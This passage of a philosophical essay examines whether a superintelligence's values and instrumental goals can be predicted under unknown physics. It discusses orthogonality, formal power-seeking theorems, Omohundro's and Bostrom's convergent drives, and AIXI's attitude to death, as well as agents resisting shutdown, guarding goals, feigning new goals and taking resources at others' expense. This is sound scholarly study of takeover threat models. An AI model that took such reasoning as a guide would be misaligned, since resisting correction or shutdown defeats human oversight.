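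Sharon Street argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) that moral realists can't convincingly explain why human values would match moral truth. Natural selection has strongly influenced what humans value. If it did so without regard to moral truth, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values came anywhere near that truth. Realists could say instead that selection favoured ancestors who perceived moral truths, but a simpler explanation is that values such as caring for one's children lead to more descendants whether or not they are right. A superintelligence that reasons from the values its own history gave it faces the same problem, and its starting values may be very different from ours.

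Realists reply that reasoning can go far beyond the purposes for which it evolved. Humans now prove theorems about infinite sets, though their ancestors had no use for them. I find this only partly convincing, because others can check a proof line by line, and it isn't clear that ethics has an equivalent.

Hume also held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If so, a superintelligence could know every moral truth and remain unmoved. Bostrom points out that the orthogonality thesis would still hold even if Hume were wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs. It might plan superbly yet never acquire those beliefs, just as Parfit's man might plan brilliantly while lacking some sensitivity to reasons. Or its mind might be so alien that it contains nothing we would recognise as a belief or a desire.

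*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* objects that designers can't simply write overriding desires into a mind. It argues that the real question is whether an agent 100,000 times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would work out, as it developed, that some things aren't worth doing. The objection concerns which minds tend to develop, so it could be right even if a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible.

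Yudkowsky's essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008) argues that no argument could persuade every possible mind. He reasons that a mind is a physical system that takes in an argument and then does something. If one system responds by doing X, another could exist that responds to the same words by doing Y. According to Arbital, minds that take a million bits to describe provide 2^1,000,000 possible exceptions to any claim that no mind has a given property.

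Realists can answer that this argument would also make arithmetic a matter of taste, since some possible mind insists that 2 + 2 = 5. Arbital concedes that the number of possible minds supports only a very weak version of orthogonality. But it argues that a mind that is wrong about sums will probably make other mistakes, while a mind that ignores morality can still count paperclips and design factories correctly.

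The dispute therefore depends on whether indifference to moral truth makes a mind worse at anything else. If it does, superintelligences would tend to be moral wherever that handicap matters. Arbital's evidence against such a handicap includes formal designs for ideal agents, which work with any utility function. But the designs it describes need vast amounts of computing, so they are better evidence about universes where computing is abundant than about those where it is scarce.

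### Pleasure and pain

Some philosophers think that anyone who feels agony or pleasure knows from the feeling itself, without a chain of argument, that agony is bad and pleasure is good. If they are right, every mind with such feelings, in any universe, has this evidence. Buhler (2023), in *What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference to what will happen*, finds this case compelling and cites work by Rawlette and Vinding, though he is highly sceptical of moral truths that don't depend entirely on sentience.

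This argument needs several further assumptions to predict what a superintelligence will value. The superintelligence has to be conscious, which the definition doesn't require. Its experience has to include pleasure and pain, not just sensations like seeing colours. It also has to move from valuing its own pleasure to valuing everyone's. Otherwise each such mind might want its own pleasure, so a million of them might want a million different things.

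If "pleasure" means whatever experience a mind is drawn to, every mind that has pleasure is drawn to it by definition, and the observer learns nothing about what such minds pursue. If it means a particular feeling, such as the one humans get from warmth or music, a mind might have that feeling and not care about it. Similarly, patients with pain asymbolia report that they feel pain but don't mind it.

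It is also uncertain whether a mind under other laws of nature would feel pleasure. If running the right program is enough for consciousness, a mind that runs as a program in the Life world could feel pleasure just as we do. If consciousness requires living tissue, or some physical property of nerve cells, then nothing in Life feels anything, however intelligently it behaves. Separate laws may also connect physical processes with experience, and these laws may differ between universes. A program that produces bliss here might then produce agony there, or no experience at all. The program would still run the same way, so the mind would seek the same state as it does here. To predict values from pleasure, the observer would need a theory of consciousness that holds outside our physics, and philosophers have not agreed on one that works for human brains.

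### How far reflection would lead

Even people who could reflect for as long as they liked might not come to agree. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, argues that future humans with superintelligent advisers are unlikely to converge on the correct moral view and want to act on it. People with different outlooks agree today that health and wealth are good, but partly because both are useful for so many purposes. With better technology, those who want the most intense pleasure and those who want their preferences satisfied could each build exactly the lives they favour, and these lives might have little in common. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare people today to two walkers who have each gone ten metres from the same spot. The walkers are still close together, but a slight difference in direction would put them far apart after a hundred miles.

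If there are objective moral truths, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect them to strike most people as weird or even alien. People might learn these truths and not care, or, if moral beliefs motivate by themselves, they might prefer not to learn the truths at all. If there are no such truths, there are too many open questions for reflection to settle. Two people could both become classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total of pleasure minus suffering, and still disagree about which experiences are best and how much each is worth.

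The second half of this argument should apply even more strongly to aliens, because they start further apart than humans do. The first half is harder to extend, because it relies on a human reluctance to hear unwelcome moral news. A mind that wanted to do whatever was best, before knowing what that was, would seek out such news.

Buhler is even less hopeful about using moral truth to predict what will happen. For a civilisation to act on a moral truth, he says, that truth must exist and be possible to recognise. The civilisation must then find what it takes to be the truth, accept it however strange it seems, be right about it, succeed in acting on it, and never drift away from it. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each of these seven conditions had an 80 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones were met, the chance of all seven holding would be about 21 per cent. He also expects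 competition to favour values that help a civilisation expand, whether or not they are true.

Wei Dai replied that the conditions may not be so separate, since perhaps no civilisation can become truly powerful without being able to do philosophy and being moved by the results. Buhler said this had changed his view somewhat, and accepted that very powerful civilisations might meet the last five conditions together. But no amount of power can bring a moral truth into existence or make it discoverable. Another reader pointed out that moral facts occasionally influence humans even though humans fall short of several of the conditions. Buhler agreed, which weakens the claim in his title. Even a small influence, repeated across many civilisations, could make some values more common, but the observer would need to know at least part of the moral truth to say which ones.

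Taylor also takes a middle position, but hers doesn't depend on moral truth. She rejects both the strong orthogonality thesis and what she calls the diagonality thesis, that final goals tend to converge on a single point as intelligence increases. Her alternative, the obliqueness thesis, is that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading all agents to the same values. One of her examples is coherence. Calculating expected utility in a complicated world takes more computing power than a weak mind has, so weak minds tend to have inconsistent preferences. As they grow smarter, their preferences become more consistent, which is itself a change in what they want.

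Taylor also doubts that anyone can cleanly separate an agent's values from its beliefs. Suppose one agent thinks rain and sun equally likely. Taking an umbrella is worth 4 to it in rain and nothing in sun, while taking a hat is worth 3 in sun and nothing in rain. The expected utilities are 2 and 1.5, so it takes the umbrella. A second agent thinks rain twice as likely as sun but cares half as much about outcomes in rain. Its expected utilities are 4/3 and 1, two thirds of the first agent's, so it makes the same choice, and an observer couldn't tell the two agents apart from this behaviour. Taylor considers this one of her weaker arguments, since someone could still hold that part of an agent's beliefs stays as fixed as its values.

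Taylor's argument from changing theories is more relevant to other universes. An agent has to state its goals in terms of what it thinks exists, and a smarter agent revises its account of what exists. Human desires for food and acceptance, for example, are much older than physics, and Taylor knows of no satisfactory way to translate them into a physicist's description of the world. A mind that would refuse any deliberate change to its goals might still discover that one of them no longer refers to anything definite. She suggests that even paperclips may be a natural thing to care about only at roughly human levels of intelligence. Her rough guess is that values come within three degrees of full convergence, though she admits she doesn't know exactly what the angle would measure.

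If she is right about changing theories, a superintelligence's goals depend partly on the best description of its universe. In the Life world that description would mention cells and patterns, and in ours perhaps fields and particles, so better understanding could lead minds in the two universes to different goals. A goal stated in purely mathematical terms, such as proving theorems, might survive the change of theory in both, but such goals could still be rare if few minds acquire them.

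## Theorems about instrumental goals and what they assume

If reasoning alone doesn't settle what a superintelligence ultimately wants, the observer might still predict what it wants as a means. According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, attaining certain things "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals and in many situations. Not knowing the physics makes those situations harder to predict, because physical laws determine which choices a mind faces.

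Several researchers have tried to prove precise versions of the thesis. Their proofs depend on assumptions about how a world works and on the theorist's choice of how to pick a goal at random.

### One outcome or three

Suppose an agent reaches a fork in the road and can't turn back once it has chosen. The left road leads to one outcome, and the right road leads to a place where the agent can choose any one of three others. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goal could represent her ignorance by giving each outcome an independent random utility between 0 and 1. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best. Three of the four are on the right, so the agent goes right with probability 3/4. With n outcomes on the right, the probability is n/(n + 1), or about 91 per cent for ten outcomes.

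This doesn't require the utilities to be independent or evenly spread. The probability would still be 3/4 if nearly every outcome were worth almost nothing to the agent, as long as ties have probability zero and swapping any two outcomes leaves the odds unchanged.

The probability depends heavily on the roads, however. With three outcomes on each side, it falls to 1/2. If there are four outcomes but the agent can turn back without penalty, both roads give access to all four, and no goal gives it a reason to prefer either road. The agent's intelligence and the way the observer draws its goal are the same in all these cases.

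Danger on the road also affects the choice. Suppose anyone who goes right has a chance p of an outcome worth 0, the bottom of the scale. The agent goes right if 1 − p times the best utility on the right exceeds the utility on the left. A utility spread evenly between 0 and 1 falls below any number x in that range with probability x, and the best of three such utilities averages 3/4, so the agent goes right with probability 3/4 × (1 − p). This is 1/2 at a risk of one third. At a risk of one half it is 3/8, so most agents would choose the road with fewer options.

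### Regions and resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gave a mathematical form to an argument that had been purely philosophical. In the paper's model, the universe consists of a finite number of regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region, and its options there depend on the resources it has allocated to that region. Resources include energy, matter, machines and techniques. The agent adds up the utilities it assigns to the final state of each region and carries out the feasible plan with the highest total.

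The main theorem relies on a "cheap lunch", a plan within one region that may need resources but never uses them up, and that eventually yields new ones. If an agent doesn't care what happens in that region, and the new resources would let it do better elsewhere, then every optimal plan extracts resources from the region. This also holds for an agent that cares a little about the region, as long as its gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose in the region.

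Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorem with a toy world made of bits. Burning a bit yields one unit of energy and leaves the bit permanently disordered, while flipping a 0 to a 1 takes one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose there are two regions with two 0s each, and the agent cares about only one. If it leaves the other region alone, it can get at most one 1, by burning one of its own 0s to flip the second. If it burns both bits in the other region, it can get two. If the agent cared about the other region too, it would still burn or set to 1 all but at most one of the bits there.

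This theorem covers every utility function of the stated form, so it doesn't require goals to be drawn at random. Its conclusion depends mostly on two assumptions about the world, that there are resources to gain without lasting loss and that they are useful somewhere else. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the theorem to answer people who think resources are so plentiful that powerful agents would ignore humanity. They argue that an agent with a large supply elsewhere would still take the smaller supply here if taking it yielded more resources than it used. That answer works for a universe with a lot of energy but not for the abundance world, where no region can add anything to what an agent already has.

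Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge several simplifications. Their agent knows more or less everything, including the laws of its world. It also stands outside that world, so they can represent its death only by adding special rules. They say that assuming independent regions is not entirely realistic even for our own physics, which has no built-in boundaries.

### Goals drawn at random

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) varies the goals instead. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. A reward function gives every state a number, and the agent follows a policy that yields the largest total reward. Reward at each step counts for a fraction γ of what it would have counted for one step earlier, so an agent with γ close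 to 1 is patient.

They define the power of a state, roughly, as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over random reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the total reward under the best policy from state s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent cannot choose where it starts, and the factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random reward. A state where it can either stay forever or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random rewards.

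These numbers depend on the distribution of rewards. If the reward always lies in the dead end, the dead end has the most power. Turner and colleagues avoid relying on one distribution by counting permutations, the different ways of assigning the same rewards to the states. Suppose the four outcomes at the fork have rewards of 10, 3, 2 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign these, and the 10 is on the left in six of them and on the right in eighteen. So going right is better in three quarters of the permutations, however probable each one is.

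The general result in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" concerns two actions that lead to states the agent can't reach in any other way. If what the agent can do after one action includes a relabelled copy of what it can do after the other, then for any reward function, at least as many permutations of it make the action with more options optimal as make the other one optimal. A related theorem covers agents that care only about their long-run average reward. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost gets stuck in a single "game over" state, while a player who avoids it has thousands of lasting possibilities. Under most reward functions, such an agent therefore does better by avoiding the ghost, though most of these functions look nothing like the game's usual score.

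In the same model, if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the power of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. A patient agent in a world of reversible moves thus has almost no general reason to prefer one position to another.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses probabilities rather than permutations and is more sceptical of convergence. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all the ways of assigning numbers to possible worlds. If she has n options, he calls one of them convergent, in a minimal sense, when her chance of choosing it is greater than 1/n. He proves that in any one-off decision between two options with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each option over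 the other. So convergence can be at most a bias towards some options, not a choice that every goal favours.

Gallow finds that Sia tends to choose options that leave less to chance, keep her desires as they are, and give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources, although in particular decisions, pursuing these may also give her more choices.

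A small example shows how a bias against chance can arise. Suppose Sia can take one outcome for certain, toss a fair coin between two others, or toss a fair coin between another two. Each of the five utilities is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A coin toss is worth the average of two utilities, so it is less often very good or very bad than the certain outcome. The certain outcome is therefore the best option with probability 23/60 (about 38 per cent), compared with 31 per cent for each coin toss. The rules of the Life world are deterministic, so a mind there would face such gambles only because of its own ignorance.

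The bias towards keeping one's desires is controversial. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

For some of his results, Gallow has to specify which decision Sia faces because, he says, he knows a very natural way to spread probabilities over desires but none over possible decisions. Someone considering a particular universe can look at the decisions that come up there, but the observer can't, because she doesn't know the laws that produce them.

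### Ranking positions by power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) tries to assume as little as possible about both goals and situations. Tarsney represents a situation as a finite tree of choices and chance events with at least three possible outcomes. From any position in the tree, an agent can bring about a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over the outcomes. On his account, an agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

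Tarsney's random agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is drawn from a distribution that meets three conditions: swapping outcomes doesn't change the probabilities, no pattern of utilities is ruled out, and the agent has zero probability of being indifferent between all outcomes. He calls a ranking of positions weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower-ranked one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

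In the simplest case, one position offers every lottery that a second offers, and some more. A random agent is then more likely to choose the first position, but not certain to, since its favorite lottery may be available in both. If the smaller set of lotteries lies strictly inside the larger one, the agent can start from any lottery in the smaller set and shift a little probability from any possible outcome to any other. Any agent that isn't indifferent to everything can do slightly better this way, so it is certain to choose the first position.

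Real choices rarely look like this, because most actions close off something that others leave open. An agent that goes right at the fork gives up the outcome on the left. Tarsney therefore also compares positions after relabelling the outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues do. This comparison guarantees only weak convergence, as one of his examples shows. Going up gives outcomes A, B and C with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If A and B trade places, the upper lottery becomes the first of the lower two, so the lower position offers strictly more. But the agent goes down only if it prefers B to A, which is as likely as not. The extra lottery appeals only to agents who would have gone down anyway. Tarsney recovers strict convergence when the relabelled set lies strictly inside the larger one.

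He also proves that no ranking that compares every pair of positions can be convergent, even weakly. With four outcomes, his proof compares two positions. One lets the agent rule out an outcome and get each of the other three with probability 1/3. The other lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. If an agent values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0, it gets an expected utility of 1 by ruling out the bad outcome, but only 5/6 by raising the probability of a good one. If it values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, it gets 1/2 by raising that outcome's probability and 1/3 by ruling out another. So random agents may tend towards either position, depending on whether most of them value many outcomes or few. Tarsney's three conditions don't determine which kind of agent is more common, and neither would a complete description of the physics.

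### Facts about worlds and choices about goals

The four treatments divide their assumptions differently.

| Treatment | What the world must be like | How goals enter |
|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | separate regions; resources to gain without lasting loss, useful elsewhere; an agent outside its world | any utility that adds up over regions and gives little or no weight to one of them |
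| Turner and colleagues | finitely many states; fixed probabilities; one move's options include a relabelled copy of another's | rewards attach to states; every permutation counts equally |
| Gallow | for some results, a particular decision with known options and odds | desires drawn at random from all functions on possible worlds |
| Tarsney | a finite tree with at least three outcomes; one position's lotteries include another's, perhaps after relabelling | swapping outcomes changes no odds; no pattern ruled out; no complete indifference |

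Some assumptions about goals are partly assumptions about physics. Tarsney, for instance, assumes that agents are certain that their utilities won't change and that they will keep maximising expected utility. This is a standard simplification, and an agent with well-protected machinery might come close to meeting it. But in the no-barrier world, any agent could rewrite another's utilities at any moment.

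Turner and colleagues acknowledge that counting every permutation equally is a choice, because people may be much more likely to give an agent some reward functions than others. Treating each state as a separate thing for an agent to care about is also a choice, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) shows that the theorem's implications depend heavily on it. Turner and colleagues argue that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, because a system that has shut down is stuck in one state. Thorstad replaces that state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. The only activity there is internal and harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains relabelled copies of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorem implies that most permutations favour going there.

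Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If real agents would go to Dreamland, engineers have an easy way to deal with agents that resist shutdown. If a sensible agent would instead see that the dream states are all much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents prefer, and the original argument about shutdown loses its force.

The fork has the same weakness. Suppose the three outcomes on the right are the same tea in a red, a blue and a green cup, and the outcome on the left is a cup of coffee. An agent that cares only about the drink goes right with probability 1/2, not 3/4. The observer could use a complete physics of another universe to count the distinct states each move can lead to, but not to learn which of them the minds there care to distinguish. She could restrict her claim to goals that depend on a few large-scale features of the world and count combinations of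 those features instead. The result would then apply only to those goals, and she would need a reason to think superintelligences have them.

### From useful things to pursued things

Bostrom infers what an agent will pursue from what would help it. Gallow and Thorstad both object to this inference. Gallow remarks that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and he might fail anyway. The dangerous road at the fork is another example. Being able to choose among three outcomes is never worse than being limited to one of them, yet most agents avoid the road if the risk is high enough.

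People sometimes reply that obtaining power and resources would have only minor drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about the agent's desires. This seems right about drawbacks such as lost time, but less so about the risk of failure. An agent that is better at reaching its goals will fail less often when success depends on skill. How far skill can reduce the risk depends partly on physics, since some dangers may be impossible to foresee or avoid.

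Thorstad adds that an agent may pursue something without pursuing very much of it. Money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about fairness, other people and the law. He argues that fears about AI depend on a much stronger claim than Bostrom's, namely that a wide range of agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. He examines leading arguments for this claim and finds that none establishes it. Turner and colleagues, for example, prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but only conjecture that patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the point about degree. They note that a state can seek power without destroying every competitor, because it may give some weight to the welfare of people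 elsewhere.

Tarsney gives a partial answer. If the set of lotteries available from one position lies strictly inside the set available from another, every agent that isn't wholly indifferent will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get the more powerful position. No expected utility maximiser prefers any position to absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. An agent with a good chance of gaining such power will therefore be tempted to try, unless its prospects are already very good or trying would sacrifice too much. But Tarsney expects his results to reveal much less about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful can't hope for anything close to absolute power. Whether one mind ever gets that chance depends on the laws and history of its universe, so this answer also requires facts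 that the observer lacks.

One agent can have great power without others having less. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that the group will accept anyone's suggestion about toppings. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Power comes at the expense of others when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and the existence of a permuted value function that favours robbery doesn't mean he could easily have had it. Adding crimes such as blackmail and murder to his options would create many more permutations that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one. He makes a similar point about AI systems that can learn values from reasonably good but imperfect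 training.

The observer knows nothing about how the mind in the other universe got its values, so she can't rule out a rearrangement by assuming that the process that produced them was good. Tarsney's symmetry condition expresses this ignorance. But the probability of 3/4 is then what she should believe given how little she knows, not how often superintelligences actually go right. If nearly all of them arose in ways that favour the outcome on the left, nearly all would go left, even though her estimate of 3/4 was reasonable.

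Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises a different problem, about what it means for an action to promote a goal. For example, opening an umbrella promotes the goal of staying dry, but not if the umbrella is full of holes. He reconstructs Bostrom's argument from the premises that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals, and that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. He considers accounts of promotion based on probability and on fit, and concludes that both undermine the argument.

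It isn't obvious, for example, what an action must be better than to promote a goal. Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent chance of success if it does nothing, 60 per cent if it follows one plan, and 90 per cent if it follows another. The weaker plan increases the chance of success compared with doing nothing, but decreases it compared with the better plan. Bostrom's wording allows either comparison. Turner and colleagues, Gallow and Tarsney avoid the difficulty by asking which option is best. That question is more useful for predicting behaviour, but answering it requires knowing all the options.

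### How an agent picks a plan

The claim that most goals favour gaining power is different from the claim that most plans for achieving some very difficult goal involve gaining power. Defending convergence as a fact about reality or the plans it allows, whatever an agent's psychology, confuses the two. Even if most successful plans involve gaining power, predicting an agent's behaviour requires an assumption about how it chooses among plans. An agent that picked a successful plan at random would probably gain power, while one that searched for the most peaceful successful plan might not.

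The claim about goals needs a similar assumption about how the agent chooses. Suppose that in some world a plan that harms others has a 95 per cent chance of success, the best harmless plan has a 90 per cent chance, and the laws of that world determine the difference. Two agents with the same final goal can still choose differently. An agent that always maximises its chance of success chooses the harmful plan, while one that discards harmful plans before picking the best of the rest chooses the harmless one.

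Even the order in which an agent considers its options can matter. Suppose the agent at the fork takes the first outcome it finds with a utility above 1/2, or the best of the four if none is that good. It goes right 48 per cent of the time if it looks at the left-hand outcome first, but 92 per cent of the time if it looks at the three on the right first. The probability returns to 3/4 if it examines the four outcomes in random order.

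A superintelligence is by definition very good at reaching its goals, so it is unlikely to settle for the first acceptable plan when a much better one is available. But an agent could refuse certain means, succeed slightly less often as a result, and still meet the definition. Tarsney suggests that under complete ignorance, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it. If so, agents might still choose the more powerful position more often than not. Absolute convergence would be impossible, though, because an agent might have an arbitrarily strong aversion to any particular action.

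### A conditional prediction

A conditional version of the thesis survives these objections. Suppose a mind must make an irreversible choice between two moves. Once all costs and risks are counted, what it can bring about after the first move includes a relabelled copy of everything it can bring about after the second. Suppose also that the mind maximizes expected utility, and that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes always gives an equally likely goal. The mind is then at least as likely to choose the first move, which gives it more options, as the second. In the special case where the moves lead to separate sets of n and m certain outcomes, respectively, and ties have probability zero, it chooses the first move with probability n/(n + m).

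This result is true in every universe, but it predicts something only where minds must choose between keeping more outcomes open and keeping fewer. No mind faces that choice in a world where every move can be undone without losing anything. To apply the result in a world with irreversible moves, the observer would have to know which moves keep more outcomes open, what minds give up by making them, and whether those minds care about the differences between the outcomes.

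## Instrumental goals tested under different physics

The theorems about instrumental goals don't specify which actions keep a mind's options open in a given world, but earlier writers had proposed specific answers. Omohundro (2008), an AI researcher, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and take resources without regard for anyone's safety, unless its designers took great care. Bostrom lists five goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people can pursue a goal without one, as they normally do when they fill out their tax returns to avoid trouble.

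The test worlds show which features of our universe the argument for each goal depends on.

### Self-preservation

The chess robot cares only about chess, but it has a reason to prevent anyone from turning it off, because it would then play no more games. More generally, an agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do something later to help achieve it. According to Bostrom, this gives the agent a reason to keep existing even if it places no value on its own survival.

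The argument applies only to an agent that can be destroyed and whose survival affects the outcome. The second condition can fail even in our universe. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of two AIs with the same goals, where the weaker might destroy itself so the stronger can take control. Bostrom notes that a software agent with exact duplicates need not care much about any one copy. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* therefore treats self-preservation as a special case of making sure that future minds with similar goals exist.

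In the Life world, a mind made of patterns needs no food or fuel, and its parts don't wear out. But a stray moving pattern can wreck it, so it has a reason to avoid or block collisions. Plentiful matter doesn't make minds in the abundance world unbreakable either, but a mind there could make as many copies of itself as it liked and would lose little if one of them died. If it wanted only a single proof that its computers could find immediately, it might have no reason to preserve itself afterwards.

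Nobody can destroy a mind in the indestructible world, so it has no need to guard against damage. But it thinks by adding to itself, so a rival could permanently stop it from thinking by building around it until it had no room left to grow. A mind there might therefore have a reason to keep some empty space around it.

Minds are in the greatest danger in the no-barrier world and may be unable to do anything about it. Hiding and moving away don't help. A mind might protect itself by changing its rivals first, but whether that works depends on what happens when two agents act at once, which the description of that world doesn't specify.

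### An ideal agent that prefers to die

An agent can care whether it survives and still prefer to die. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies this in AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that learns from experience and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. AIXI predicts using a version of the universal prior.

Some programs in that prior stop producing output, so AIXI's probabilities for what it will observe next can add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9, Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die, meaning that it will observe nothing more and take no more actions. The agent adds up rewards only over the observations it might have, so the missing probability contributes nothing to the total. This implicitly gives death a value of exactly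 0.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent can either live forever on a reward of 0.3 per step or take an action that kills it at once. Death is worth 0, so the agent lives. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes living worth −0.7 per step while death is still worth 0, so the agent kills itself.

Here, subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the value only of futures in which the agent is alive. Normally, when all the probabilities add up to 1, the same shift lowers the value of every option equally and leaves their order unchanged.

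Martin and colleagues prove general versions of this for an agent that knows exactly how its environment works. If rewards are never negative and some available action has positive value, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it immediately. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. Designers could prevent this reversal by adding death to the model as an explicit state and shifting its reward along with the others.

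Whether an agent preserves itself may also depend on its beliefs about death. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) suggests that AIXI would probably commit suicide if its upbringing had convinced it that it would go to heaven, meaning maximal reward forever, and probably wouldn't if it expected hell.

An agent that has to learn about its environment may also become careless. Suppose it initially considers two environments equally likely. Both produce the same observations, but one carries a 10 per cent risk of death at every step and the other is safe. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the risky environment by 0.9. After 50 steps, it considers the safe one about 194 times as likely, even if it has been in the risky one all along. Only dying would be evidence against the safe environment, and the agent can't learn from its own death. It may still believe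 that jumping off a cliff would kill it, because it hasn't jumped and survived.

No program can compute AIXI, and Martin and colleagues warn that agents people could build may behave differently. Their result still means that an observer could know a mind is destructible and extremely capable without knowing how it ranks death against the lives it could lead. An agent that cares about the state of the world can judge death by what would happen afterwards. An agent that cares only about its own stream of rewards needs some value for the end of the stream, and neither its intelligence nor the laws of physics determine that value.

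### Keeping one's goals

In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) imagines an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. Judged by its original goal, this is worse than being switched off, because the agent will now use all its skill to destroy books. Bostrom agrees that keeping one's final goals is in a sense more fundamental than staying alive. A software agent can give up its body, memories and personality and still achieve its goal if its successors share that goal.

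This argument works only if an agent's goals can change, its later actions depend on them, and it can act to keep them. Even then, an agent may have reason to change its goals. It may want to become compassionate as an end in itself, others may reward it for changing, or it may gain from making a binding commitment. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the example of an agent that gives itself a real desire to retaliate, even when retaliating would harm it, and shows this to its enemies so that they leave it alone.

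According to an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), this may not be a change of final goals, because the agent could keep its old goals "in reserve" while pretending to have new ones. That would work only if the others couldn't inspect the agent's machinery, and how easily minds can inspect one another depends partly on physics. In the indestructible world, the agent couldn't delete the old goal, but it could perhaps build new machinery that ignored it.

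In the indestructible world, the original record of a mind's goal is safe forever, but the mind needs new parts for every thought, and a mistake in one of them could make it act on a different goal. It couldn't remove the faulty part afterwards, so it has a strong reason to check each part before adding it.

In the Life world, a collision could scramble the record of an agent's goal, and the agent might be unable to reconstruct the record from what was left. Keeping spare copies would help. In the abundance world, copies use no scarce resources, and the agent never needs to simplify its goals to save storage.

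A mind in the no-barrier world has just as much reason to want its goals left alone, but it may have no way to protect them. It also can't make a convincing commitment by changing its goals in public, since anyone could change them back a moment later.

### Better thinking

Better reasoning leads to better choices, so many agents should want it, whatever their final goals. Bostrom adds that most will value information. In standard models, information is worth how much better an agent expects to do with it than without it. Suppose a prize worth 10 is behind one of two doors, each equally likely. An agent that has to guess expects 5, so learning which door to open is worth another 5. If the agent would open the left door whatever it learned, the information is worth nothing.

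These models assume that the agent doesn't value ignorance for its own sake and that nobody else can see what it knows. Thinking also uses resources. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, which swims as a larva until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain. An agent with reliable expert advisers may likewise have little need for intelligence of its own.

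Omohundro and Bostrom disagree about how far an agent should go in removing its own inconsistencies. Omohundro expects a self-improving system to look for every exploitable weakness, including ones nobody has exploited yet, and to remove them if that doesn't take too many resources. Bostrom replies that an agent that expects to meet no clever bookmakers, or simply refuses to bet, may lose little and save effort by keeping some incoherent beliefs. How much of this work is worth doing depends on the resources it takes, which vary with physics.

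The number of plans an agent should examine before choosing one can depend heavily on how much value it loses by examining each. Suppose the agent can examine as many plans as it likes, and each plan's value is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of k plans is worth k/(k + 1) on average, so one more plan adds 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)). If the agent loses 0.01 for each plan it examines and fixes the number in advance, it should examine nine. If it loses 0.0001 per plan, it should examine 99. If it loses 0.3 per plan, it should take the first one it finds, because a second adds only about 0.17 on average.

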